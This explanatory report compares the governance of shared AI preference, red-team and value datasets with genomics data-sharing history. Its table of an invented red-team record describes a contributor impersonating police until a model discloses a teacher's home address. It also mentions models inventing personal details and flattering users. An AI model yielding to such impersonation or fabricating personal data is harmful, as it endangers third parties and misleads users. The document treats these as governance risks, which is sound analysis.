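# Governing shared human feedback and preference datasets: lessons from genomic data sharing

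## What AI feedback datasets contain

Developers build an AI chatbot in two broad stages. First, they train a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text, on a very large body of writing. The model can then continue almost any text fluently, but it does not reliably help the user or refuse dangerous requests. In the second stage, people compare the model's answers, try to make it behave badly, or explain what they want from it, and developers use this feedback to adjust the model. Adjusting a model to do what people want is called alignment. A feedback dataset is any shared collection of human judgements or conversations that developers use to align or evaluate models.

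Some AI feedback datasets are publicly available to download. Others require an application, and many never leave the company that collected them. Whoever collects a dataset usually also sets the rules for it. Geneticists have worked on a similar problem for about three decades. Human DNA records are most useful to science when many laboratories can study them, but the people they come from may be harmed if the wrong person obtains them. Geneticists have tried several arrangements for consent, access, privacy and the return of benefits, and some of them failed. How much of that experience applies to AI feedback depends first on what a feedback record contains.

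### How human choices train a model

The most common unit of feedback is the preference label, a record that one person preferred one model answer to another, or rated it higher. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic gathered such labels from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two answers, picked one, and continued the conversation from there, making about four choices per conversation. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer for the helpfulness data. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get harmful answers from the model and picked the more harmful one.

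People cannot rate every answer a model will ever give, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads an answer and returns a score. The fitting usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose a is 1.5 and b is 0.5. The gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty on the reward model is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the crowdworker picked A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if she picked B. The larger penalty shifts the scores much further. After many thousands of labels, the reward model can be used in place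 of the crowd. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot without a separate reward model. Each training item is a message with one chosen and one rejected answer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. An answer's implied score is a constant multiplied by the rise in its log-probability compared with a frozen copy of the original chatbot. The same formula converts the two implied scores into a predicted preference. If the constant is 0.1, and the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 6 while the rejected answer's falls by 4, the scores differ by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which again gives a predicted preference of 0.73.

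Both methods need only the message, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, with no information about who made the choice. The strength of the preference is also optional. Bai and colleagues collected it, but they used it only to drop the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Other fields in a feedback dataset mostly serve research on the feedback itself, such as why people disagree. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The labels alone don't show whether such disagreement comes from carelessness or an honest difference in values. Researchers can investigate this if the dataset includes an annotator ID, a code that links all the labels from one contributor without naming them.

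### Three kinds of record

The three records below are invented, but their fields follow real releases. "Contributor" means the person whose judgements or words are in the dataset.

The preference label in the invented record is modelled loosely on Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built at Meta and described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). Their contributors picked one answer out of four and gave written reasons for 44% of the choices. The invented record keeps only one of the three rejected answers.

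| Field | Invented content | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Asks how to support a sister, Dana, who has multiple sclerosis and is hiding it from the bakery in Ludlow where she works | Dana, if her employer reads it |
| Chosen answer | Advice to listen, with a note on Dana's rights at work | Dana again, since the answer repeats her name and illness |
| Rejected answer | Advice to ring the bakery and explain | The public, slightly, if someone trains a model on the labels in reverse |
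| Reason for the choice | "My boss found out about my own diagnosis and cut my shifts" | The contributor |
| Annotator ID | 0412 | The contributor, because it ties this remark to all her others |
| Country, age band, gender | UK, 45–54, female | The contributor, in combination with the rest |

The last row holds quasi-identifiers, details that do not name a person but narrow down who they are when combined with others. The contributor knew she was taking part, but her sister Dana did not, and the contributor cannot consent on Dana's behalf.

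A red-team transcript is a recorded conversation in which someone tried to make a model produce harmful output. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 of these transcripts from Anthropic, with a datasheet that lists every field.

| Field | Invented content | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Posing as a police officer, the contributor asks for a named teacher's home address, and the model supplies one at the third request | The teacher; the contributor, whose words look ugly out of context; the public, if the trick works elsewhere |
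| Task description | "Pretend to be police to get an address" | The public: it states the method in one line |
| Contributor's rating of success | 4 on a scale of 0 to 4 | The public: it lets a reader pick out the attacks that worked |
| Automated harmlessness scores | −3.2 for the transcript, 0.9 for the description | The public, for the same reason |
| Model type and size | Trained with human feedback; 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) | The public, if a similar model is still in service |
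| Contributor's number | 207 | The contributor |
| Recruitment platform | Amazon's Mechanical Turk | The contributor, slightly |
| Topic tags from later reviewers | "Privacy" | The public: the tags work as an index |

Personal details in the transcripts, such as the teacher's address, may be fictitious. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that sought personal information, and when they checked some of the answers by hand, they found that the model had made the details up. A false address can still send an angry stranger to someone's home. The ratings of attack success are also less reliable than they look. When three reviewers re-scored a sample of 1,000 transcripts, agreement among them and the original contributor was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so sorting the file by success gives only a rough ordering.

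The contributor's number links all the transcripts written by the same person. About 50 of the crowdworkers wrote some 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 transcripts each. Anyone who matched one of these workers' numbers to a name would have hundreds of pages of cruelty and criminal schemes that the person wrote because the instructions asked for it.

Value elicitation data are survey answers, interviews or deliberations that record what people want from AI or believe is right. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known open example, collected from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey and then held up to six conversations with models from a pool of 21. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four models answered, and the person scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

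| Field | Invented content | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital and employment status | 38, woman, widowed, works part-time | The contributor |
| Countries of birth and residence | Malawi, Estonia | The contributor, since very few people fit |
| Religion, in her own words | "Raised a Jehovah's Witness, now nothing" | The contributor |
| Values, in her own words | "Honesty. I left my community over it and my parents still don't know why" | The contributor and her parents |
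| Instructions for an ideal AI | "Don't preach. Admit when you don't know" | Nobody |
| Importance of an AI sharing her values, 0–100 | 71 | Nobody, taken alone |
| Opening message on a controversial subject | Argues that assisted dying should be legal | The contributor, in a place where that view is risky |
| Scores for four answers, 1–100 | 88, 64, 40, 12 | The contributor, slightly, since they show which way she leans |
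| Participant ID | 931 | The contributor, because it joins the survey to every conversation |

The risk in this record falls almost entirely on the contributor and her family, whereas in the red-team transcript the public appears in six of eight rows. A rule written for one kind of data may therefore suit another badly. PRISM is a further difficulty because its purpose depends on the link that creates the risk. Kirk and colleagues attached every rating to a detailed profile so that researchers could see whose preferences a model learns. Nearly all their participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. On whether an AI should share their values, the average was 54 and the answers varied widely, so averages alone would not show who holds which view.

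### The main open datasets

WildChat is a log of ordinary use without preference labels, and it fits none of the three kinds neatly. Its creators offered users free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for permission to collect and publish their conversations. A large share of the log is toxic. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the first release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and more than a dozen languages, with about half the conversations in English. The larger WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025.

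The table compares WildChat, PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic's two releases. The figures for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless set (HH) come from the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Contributors | What links one person's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (2022) | Choices between two answers, all in English | 169,352 comparisons | 115 reported, probably too low | Nothing |
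| Anthropic red-team release (2022) | Attack transcripts with ratings | 38,961 attacks | 324 | A number per person |
| PRISM (2024) | Survey profiles and scored conversations | 27,172 interactions in 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | An ID and a full profile |
| Community Alignment (2026) | Choices among four answers, 66% not in English | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | An ID |
| WildChat, first release | Ordinary chats | More than 1 million conversations | Unknown | A scrambled internet address and a region |
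| WildChat-4.8M, public version | Ordinary chats, toxic ones removed | 3,199,860 conversations | Unknown | A scrambled internet address, country and state |

Several of these numbers need care. The 115 contributors to HH, for example, appear to be only those who answered a demographic survey. Bai and colleagues report replies from 115 general workers and from 28 in a "select" group who did much of the work, while Ganguli and colleagues report that 115 of their 324 red-teamers filled in the form. The true total for HH is therefore higher. The undercount may matter less than it seems, because at an early stage roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. Much of what models have learned from HH therefore reflects the preferences of a very small group. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of HH's contents by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, still describes the dataset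 as widely used.

Comparisons also differ in how many preference pairs they yield. An HH comparison yields one chosen-and-rejected pair. A choice among four answers, as in Community Alignment, yields three, and four separate scores in PRISM can yield six. Community Alignment is therefore about four times the size of HH when counted in pairs, but less than one and a half times its size when counted in comparisons, as in the table.

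WildChat contains many duplicate and repetitive conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started from the 3.2 million public conversations and found more than 330,000 exact duplicates. After everything already in the first release was removed, roughly one million English conversations were left, and a filter for repeated phrasing reduced these to 247,830. The analysis in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) stops before September 2024 because of sudden spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period. The number of people behind the data is unknown. After cleaning, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* counted 1,830,631 scrambled internet addresses, but a household can share one address and one person can use several. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) describes linking chats from different addresses when the researchers suspected they came from a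 single user.

### How far AI feedback has replaced people

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model, rather than a person, compares two answers and picks the better one according to written instructions. The rest of the training is unchanged. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges its own output against a written list of principles and rewrites it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call synthetic data an emerging trend and attribute it to the need for more labels than people can supply. They also note a drawback, which is that the judging model and whoever writes its instructions replace the contributors in deciding what counts as a good answer.

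As of 2026, AI judges are routine in research. Zhang and colleagues used one to relabel the PRISM conversations and then to grade the models they trained on the result. On 120 comparisons that people had labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels 86% of the time on one dimension of values and 78% on another. Leading developers seldom publish the mix of human and machine labels behind their commercial chatbots, so any percentage would be a guess. The research supports using an AI judge for bulk labelling only after people have said what to look for and checked a sample.

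Human feedback is still needed to learn what people want. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in five countries choose among answers that expressed different values, then compared their choices with what 21 leading models wrote by default. The models' English answers matched only 41% of the human preferences. They clustered around secular values and self-expression, while many respondents leaned towards tradition or security. These two dimensions describe human values only coarsely, and the models have since changed. Still, an AI judge with the same leanings would be unlikely to identify the other 59% of preferences by itself.

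The same experiments also offer some support for relying on models. When the researchers told a single model to write four answers with diverse values, the share of answer sets with at least one traditional option rose from 15% to 60%. The models could produce the range of views but did not by default. So human data is needed less to supply the views than to establish how many people hold each one and who they are.

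Developers also use human records to build models that stand in for people. Ganguli and colleagues note that an early system that used a language model in place of human attackers started from about 5,000 human conversations. Researchers used the 247,830 filtered WildChat conversations to train and test simulated users. If machines take over routine choices between two answers, the human data that developers still want will tend to be personal: profiles, reasons, stated values and real conversations. Developers may then collect less human data overall, but a larger share of it may be sensitive.

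The terms of release vary a good deal. Anthropic put its red-team transcripts on a public site where anyone may download them. Ganguli and colleagues had consulted outside experts and three other companies, but wrote that they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum. WildChat's public version is licensed for any use with attribution. Readers must apply for access to *WildChat 4.8M Full*, which keeps the toxic conversations, and "for research purposes" is too vague a reason, according to the dataset card. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chats that users had made public through share links, may be used only for research, and its terms forbid attempts to identify anyone.

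These terms mostly cover whole files or conversations, while the risks come from particular fields. Dana's illness, contributor 207's number and the rating that marks a successful attack endanger different people, and each is useful to different researchers. Anyone who governs such data must decide which of these fields should be open, to whom, and on what terms.

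## How genomics moved from open release to controlled access

At first, geneticists made all their data public almost as soon as they produced it. Over the next two decades they added restrictions, each in response to a particular problem, and in 2018 they lifted one of them.

### Bermuda and daily release

The Human Genome Project, begun in 1990, was a publicly funded effort to read a reference copy of human DNA. By early 1996, laboratories in five countries were ready to start large-scale sequencing (reading DNA letter by letter). Two of their funders called a planning meeting in Bermuda: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. An American rule already gave laboratories six months to deposit their data, and geneticists commonly waited until they had a paper to publish. Under the Bermuda Principles agreed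 at the meeting, laboratories would instead put assembled stretches of more than 1,000 letters into a public database as soon as possible, preferably every day.

Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones (2017), in *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons*, trace the decision partly to logistics. Several centres might sequence the same interesting region, and funders wanted to check that each centre delivered what it had promised. Patents were also a concern. NIH itself had applied for patents on gene fragments in the early 1990s, before anyone knew what most of the genes did, and companies were building businesses on similar claims. Early publication would block many such patents. The scientists wanted to keep the centres from gaining "a privileged position in the exploitation and control of human sequence information", according to the wording reproduced in *Genomic data sharing*.

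Neither reason strictly required daily release. The practice came from biologists studying a nematode worm, who had shared their data this way for years. Their leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, ran the session that drafted the principles. Some colleagues feared that haste would lower quality, and others pointed to a US law that lets universities patent inventions made with public grants.

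The funders prevailed because they controlled the money. By early 1998, large sequencing grants in every participating country required daily release. Germany had previously given its researchers three months to file patents first, and Japan's policy had also conflicted with daily release. Warning letters from the American and British funders helped change both policies. Cook-Deegan and colleagues note that the threat of exclusion carried weight because NIH and the Wellcome Trust could have sequenced the genome without the others.

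They had no such control over Celera Genomics, which sequenced the genome in competition with the public project. Celera charged subscribers and gave non-commercial users free access to only limited portions of its data. The economist Heidi Williams later estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced follow-on research and the development of diagnostic tests by 20–30%, compared with genes that the public project had sequenced first. Her estimate is one of the few measurements of how restricting data affects later work. However, Celera was protecting its income, and rules that protect privacy may have a larger or smaller effect.

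### Fort Lauderdale and the first analysis

Daily release created a grievance among the people doing the sequencing. A centre could spend years producing data and then watch a stranger publish the first analysis. In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 producers, users, database managers and journal editors to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to settle the matter. Their agreement appears in the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), and it divides the duties among three parties:

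- Funders should make free release a condition of their grants, and pay for central databases, for upkeep of the data and for the producers' own first analyses.
- Producers should release good data immediately and without restriction, and publish an early description of the project that others can cite.
- Users should cite that description and respect the producers' interest in publishing first.

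The attendees left the users' duty as a matter of courtesy because guaranteeing compliance would have required the kind of restriction that rapid release was meant to avoid. They asked producers to accept occasional breaches as "a necessary risk". They also limited the arrangement to projects whose main purpose was to create a shared resource. Laboratories that gathered data to test their own hypotheses could choose to share early, and the attendees suggested rewarding those that did.

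All three parties to the agreement were scientists or their funders. The agreement gave no role to the people whose DNA was in the databases, and it does not contain the word "consent". This omission was minor for a reference sequence with no medical history attached.

### Patients' records and dbGaP

The privacy risk became large when geneticists began studying disease. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without an illness, often at hundreds of thousands of points, to find variants that are more common among the patients. The study needs each person's DNA alongside details of their health. If such a record were released, an employer or insurer could learn something the person had told only a doctor.

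In 2006 NIH opened the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) to hold these studies. A genotype is a person's set of DNA variants, and a phenotype is an observable trait such as weight or a diagnosis. Anyone could read descriptions of the studies and their summary statistics, which are group-level figures such as how common a variant is among people with asthma. Individual records, even without names, were under controlled access, which means that NIH released them only to applicants it had approved for a stated purpose and bound by conditions. Cook-Deegan and colleagues point out that the participants had never agreed to have their data posted on the internet.

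NIH (2007) published its policy the following year, after 196 written comments and a public meeting. Some commenters had asked why the data could not stay with the institutions that collected it. NIH answered in the policy that a central database could apply the same security and access rules to every study, make studies easier to combine, and remove a person's record in one place if they withdrew, though researchers would keep any copies they had already received.

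NIH also believed it was already "feasible and increasingly straightforward" to identify people from raw DNA and health records, so it required safeguards beyond removing names. Institutions had to certify that an ethics or privacy board had considered the risks to participants, their families and wider groups. A data access committee, which decides applications for controlled-access data, would then check each proposed use against what participants had consented to. Approved users signed a data use agreement that also bound their institutions. They promised to report on their work every year and not to try to identify anyone, sell the data or pass it on. NIH would publish their names and what they planned to use the data for.

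The same policy made the courtesy agreed at Fort Lauderdale a rule. Other researchers could analyse a new dataset at once, but for up to twelve months only its producers could publish results from it. NIH had first proposed nine months but lengthened the period after complaints.

Many researchers still used the data under these controls. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 2,200 investigators obtained data from 304 studies under the 2007 policy and published over 900 papers. These figures do not include researchers who saw the application form and decided not to apply.

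### The withdrawal of 2008

The public tier was based on the assumption that a figure computed over a thousand people reveals nothing about any one of them. In August 2008 a team led by David Craig at the Translational Genomics Research Institute in Phoenix published a method for telling from pooled figures alone whether a particular person had been in a study. NIH scientists replicated the work, according to ScienceNOW (2008). On 25 August NIH removed the summary statistics of individual studies from its public sites and required researchers to apply for them. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute, a large genomics centre in Boston, also withdrew theirs.

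NIH (2008) did not present the move to controlled access as a response to a breach. An attacker would first need a DNA profile of the target with at least 10,000 markers, which few people outside research could get. A match would show only that the person belonged to a group, such as the patients in a diabetes study. But NIH expected profiles to become easier to obtain. Its *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) adds that NIH staff were investigating whether the method could also expose a participant's blood relatives. Elizabeth Nabel, who headed the oversight committee, said, "We wanted to err on the side of caution" (quoted in Open Access News, 2008).

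Clabby (2009), in *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back*, interviewed researchers on both sides of the decision to restrict access. Brad Malin, who studies genetic privacy at Vanderbilt University, expected it to hinder ordinary researchers looking for patterns across diseases. David Karp, a physician in Texas, suspected that participants would accept more risk than the people deciding for them, and proposed telling participants about the risk and letting them choose. Laura Lyman Rodriguez of NIH's genome institute conceded that the risk was very small, but argued that studies had typically promised donors confidentiality and officials were no longer certain they could keep that promise.

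The withdrawal is easy to defend as an emergency measure, since NIH could restore the files later but could not take back a leak. But scientists had already downloaded the data 491 times. The files then stayed behind the application process for ten years. Kaiser (2012) reported in *NIH Unperturbed by New Way of Peering into Personal Genomic Data* that NIH took no new steps when another team published a way to link a person's DNA to anonymous records in 2012.

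### Consent in 2014, reopening in 2018

NIH then widened its rules with the Genomic Data Sharing Policy (NIH, 2014), which covers all large-scale genomic research it funds but generally leaves out studies of fewer than 100 people. The policy mainly changed the rules on consent. Researchers had been free to remove the name from a leftover tissue sample and sequence it without asking anyone. NIH now called this "no longer ethically tenable", because the risk of tracing such samples to their donors was growing and people increasingly expected researchers to ask. From January 2015, NIH expected researchers to get consent even for samples with names removed, and to put individual records on the open internet only if participants had explicitly agreed.

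Some commenters on the draft warned about cost. Others feared that people would refuse such wide sharing, and that studies would become biased if some groups refused more often than others. NIH still expected researchers to seek consent for wide sharing, but it continued to accept data with narrower consent. It dropped the twelve-month publication rule because users who combined several datasets could not keep track of the different dates. Researchers who broke the terms could lose their funding. NIH said it had found some violations, such as sharing data with unapproved colleagues, but that none had harmed a participant.

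The summary statistics were still closed in 2017, when NIH asked for comments on a proposal to let people see most of them after clicking to accept some terms. In the responses that NIH (2022) compiled, Jeffrey Barrett of the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute, a British sequencing centre, called the benefits "enormous" and the risks "very close to zero". He thought the attack had always been far-fetched, because someone would need to have a person's DNA sequence already and would use it only to learn whether that person had joined a study. He also opposed the click-through, which he said would stop other websites from sharing the statistics.

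The United South and Eastern Tribes Sovereignty Protection Fund, which represents 27 Native American nations, objected on different grounds. It asked NIH to remove all tribal data, at every level of access, unless both the individual and their nation had consented. It cited past research that had harmed tribal communities, including the use of genomic data from the Havasupai Tribe. A statistic about a whole community can harm its members without identifying any of them, so the low risk of a match that Barrett described does not resolve this objection.

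NIH sided largely with Barrett. From 1 November 2018 anyone could again see the summary statistics of most studies, with no click-through. Green (2018), the head of NIH's genome institute (NHGRI), explained the decision in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*. NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used summary statistics to match a person to a study, apart from research designed to prove it possible. Meanwhile, journals had kept publishing these statistics, and other groups had built popular public databases of them. According to NHGRI's *GSR update FAQs*, researchers use the statistics to check one another's results and to judge whether a variant in a genetic test is likely to matter.

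The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who made a match would have little reason to announce it. The other half of Green's argument is stronger. Similar figures were available elsewhere throughout the decade, so the restriction removed only part of the risk while requiring extra time and paperwork from researchers.

NIH kept an exception for studies that an institution marks as sensitive, for example because they involve an isolated population or a stigmatised condition. According to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018), institutions had until 1 May 2019 to mark their older studies and could ask for more time. If they did nothing, NIH could make those studies' figures public. The tribes had argued that institutions should not make this choice alone, and several scientists agreed for other reasons. John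 Quackenbush of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston wanted NIH staff to review each claim of sensitivity, so that institutions could not use it to protect their own scientific opportunities, but NIH left the choice to the institutions.

Unlike summary statistics, individual records are still not openly released, but many more researchers can now get access to them. On 30 June 2026 NIH (2026) released data from more than 747,000 participants in All of Us, its programme to collect health records and DNA from people across the United States. The release includes over 535,000 whole genomes, and nearly 23,000 researchers have published more than 1,400 papers using the programme's data. Researchers register, pay nothing, and work through a cloud platform. The rules may change again, because NIH (2025) has proposed revising the 2014 policy.

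### How far feedback data is comparable

Genomic data poses the same problem as PRISM's profiles, because disease researchers need DNA linked to medical histories, and that link also makes a record risky to share. Some users in both fields need only group statistics, so an organisation sharing preference data could copy dbGaP's two tiers almost directly, opening average ratings to everyone and requiring an application for linked profiles. Neither field can recall a file after releasing it.

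Genomic data and human feedback become outdated at different rates. Byrd, Greene and colleagues (2020), in *Responsible, practical genomic data sharing that accelerates research*, rate data as riskier the longer it stays true of a person. A genome lasts for life, while the level of fat in the blood can change with a meal. Feedback can remain risky even after a person's opinions change, because an old opinion can still embarrass or endanger them, and free-text answers contain facts that stay true, such as a diagnosis or a break with a religious community. The usefulness of feedback probably fades faster than the risk. A genome sequenced in 2006 still describes the same person, whereas a choice between two answers from a 2022 chatbot provides rather little information about current chatbots. A year-long wait before publishing, which geneticists could tolerate, would therefore be a greater problem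 for AI researchers.

A person's DNA also exposes their relatives. Police have identified suspects, including the Golden State Killer, by searching DNA databases for their relatives, and Byrd and colleagues report that a court allowed police with a warrant to search one database whether or not its users had agreed. An ethics board can foresee the risk to relatives because every genome carries it. A preference label alone reveals nothing about a person's relatives, but free text may expose a relative (like Dana in the invented record), a colleague or a stranger, and someone has to read the text to find out.

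The usual genomic safeguard works poorly in such cases. NIH's 2007 policy told researchers to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses and internet addresses. Researchers can delete most of these from a medical table because they sit in their own columns, but a name can turn up in any sentence of a conversation. Even with her name removed, Dana's illness and the town where she works might identify her. Identifiers that are easy to delete are not always removed either, since WildChat's public version keeps internet addresses in scrambled form.

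People usually join genetic studies as patients or volunteers, and each gives one genome. Feedback workers are often paid by the task, so those who dislike the terms of sharing may have to give up the income too. Some also contribute far more than others. About 50 workers produced most of Anthropic's red-team transcripts, so an average over the transcripts can reveal more about each of them than an average over thousands of patients would reveal about any one patient.

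Readers could also learn something harmful from red-team transcripts, a risk that the rules for human genomic data barely address. Byrd and colleagues mention the genomes of dangerous pathogens as a similar case and expect it to be rare. The committees that control access to human genomic data mainly ask whether a proposed use fits the participants' consent and protects their privacy, which is not enough for a file of successful attacks on a chatbot.

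The largest difference between genomic and preference datasets may be who owns them. NIH and the Wellcome Trust could insist on the Bermuda Principles because the laboratories needed their grants, and NIH can still withhold money from anyone who breaks its terms. No funder has that power over Anthropic or Meta, whose position is closer to that of Celera, the private company that competed with the public genome project.

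Genomics companies sometimes shared data voluntarily. From 1993, the drug company Merck paid to have gene fragments sequenced and released the sequences publicly, usually within 48 hours, partly to stop smaller firms from patenting them. Makers of DNA chips supported a similar effort for common variants, because a single chip might otherwise have needed hundreds of licences. Both gained more from free raw material than from owning a share of it. AI developers might share red-team transcripts for the same reason, since doing so would spare each of them from rediscovering the same weaknesses. They have less reason to give away the preference labels that make one chatbot better than another. Public funders could attach conditions to the feedback data that universities collect with their grants, but those conditions would not apply to data that companies collect themselves.

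## What replication gains from open feedback data

Without a company's preference labels, outsiders must take its word on whether an alignment method worked as reported, whose preferences the model learned, and how many of the labels were mistakes. Testing the finished chatbot is a poor way to answer these questions. If it flatters users, for instance, the cause may be the labels, the text it first trained on, or the training method.

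### Rerunning, reanalysing and collecting afresh

The simplest check is to rerun the original analysis on the original data and see whether the results match. This requires the exact files, the code, and the split between training and test items, but no fields beyond those the first team used. A secure platform would work as well as a download if it had enough computing power to train a model. Open labels do not always make a full rerun possible. Anthropic published its HH comparisons but not the models it trained on them, so outsiders can train a new reward model on the labels but cannot repeat the whole experiment.

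Reanalysis means using the same data to answer a new question. The people who collect a dataset cannot easily predict which fields later researchers will need. Researchers often need fields that are not used in training, such as annotator IDs, written reasons and profiles. These fields are also the most likely to expose a contributor.

Researchers can collect the data afresh without any of the original records if they have the messages, the candidate answers, the instructions and the recruitment method, and can ask new people. Only a fresh collection can show that the original contributors were unusual, which is a real possibility for HH because so few people produced most of its early labels. Fresh collection is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid the contributors to Community Alignment between $28 and $90 an hour. If new contributors choose differently from those of 2022, the reason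 may only be that opinions have changed since then.

### What later researchers learned from PRISM

PRISM has been public since 2024, and later users have gone well beyond what Kirk and colleagues did with it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard training methods can teach models values that people hold but models rarely express. They kept the opening messages of the PRISM conversations and prepared three sets of answers. The first set was PRISM's original answers, from 21 models. For the second, a single model from Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, wrote each answer independently. For the third, the same model wrote four deliberately varied answers at once. An AI judge then picked whichever answer was closer to a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices and counted how often each one beat its original version on that value.

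The trained models won about as often as chance would predict with both PRISM's original answers and the independently written ones. With the deliberately varied answers, the methods that adjust the model itself won roughly 70–90% of the time. If all the available answers are secular, a religious person's choice among them reveals almost nothing about religion, and recruiting more religious people would not help.

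The same judge picked the training labels and scored the results, so the win rates measure how well a model learned the judge's idea of tradition. Zhang and colleagues reply that the judge was the same for all three versions, so the difference between them must come from the answers. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but the experiment does not show that traditional people would prefer the retrained models. It used neither the human ratings nor the profiles in PRISM.

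Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, used almost everything that Zhang and colleagues had left out. They read the 1,500 answers in which PRISM's participants described, in their own words, how an AI should behave. One researcher coded every answer for the values it mentioned, and another independently coded a tenth of them. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and no other value came up in more than 23%.

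The written responses in PRISM show that people meant different things by factual answers, which nearly everyone had appeared to value on the sliders. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims that they believed others were suppressing. A model that satisfied one of these groups could easily annoy another. People also disagreed openly about how human an AI should seem. Of the 229 who mentioned this, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned limits on what an AI may say, 65% were in favour and 23% against.

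The coding is rather subjective. The two researchers' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Participants also wrote whatever came to mind, so the 2% who asked for privacy are probably not the only ones who care about it. But anyone who doubts the coding can download the 1,500 answers and code them again.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked facts in 50 of the conversations. They found 12 responses that made factual claims, and 9 of these contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often participants prefer false answers, but nobody could have found them from the ratings alone.

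Even open data limits researchers when contributors did not record their reasons. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models infer written principles from the choices in PRISM and two other public collections, then used the principles to predict choices the models had not seen. The predictions were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two ways of applying the same principles (asking a language model to judge, or taking a majority vote across the principles) agreed on only 73% of comparisons. The principles may have missed what people cared about, or people may have chosen inconsistently. Researchers cannot tell which from PRISM, because only one person rated the answers to each message.

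### How many labels are mistakes

Errors in a popular dataset affect many projects at once. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, researchers often train reward models on just a few public preference datasets. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning such data. They applied each method to four open datasets and compared a Llama model trained on the cleaned version with one trained on the uncleaned version.

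The method that did best overall uses a committee of six public reward models. A label counts as doubtful if more than half of its members score the rejected answer above the chosen one. Yeh and Li then either removed the doubtful comparisons or swapped their labels. The figures below are the average scores a separate reward model gave to the trained model's answers, and are comparable only within a row.

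| Dataset | Uncleaned | Doubtful labels removed | Doubtful labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing doubtful labels helped on all four datasets, but swapping them helped only on HH and did serious damage on PKU-SafeRLHF. If most of these labels were misclicks, swapping them should have worked. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged items in HelpSteer2 and found that the user's message was often the problem. Some users had only said hello, or had asked for product descriptions without naming the products. Neither answer to such a message is much good, whichever one is labelled as better.

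Nobody has a list of the wrong labels, so Yeh and Li could not count how many the committee correctly flagged or how many good ones it removed. This matters because reward models were used to flag doubtful labels and another reward model was used to score the outcome. If all of them favour majority preferences, the committee will flag an honest minority preference as an error, and the final score will rise when that preference is removed.

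Preferences differ between datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text down into features a person can name, such as informality. They distinguish the preferences a dataset could reveal, given the answers on offer, from those its contributors expressed. They found that Reddit users favour jokes and an informal tone while contributors to HH and PRISM disfavour them, so a developer who pools these datasets is combining conflicting preferences.

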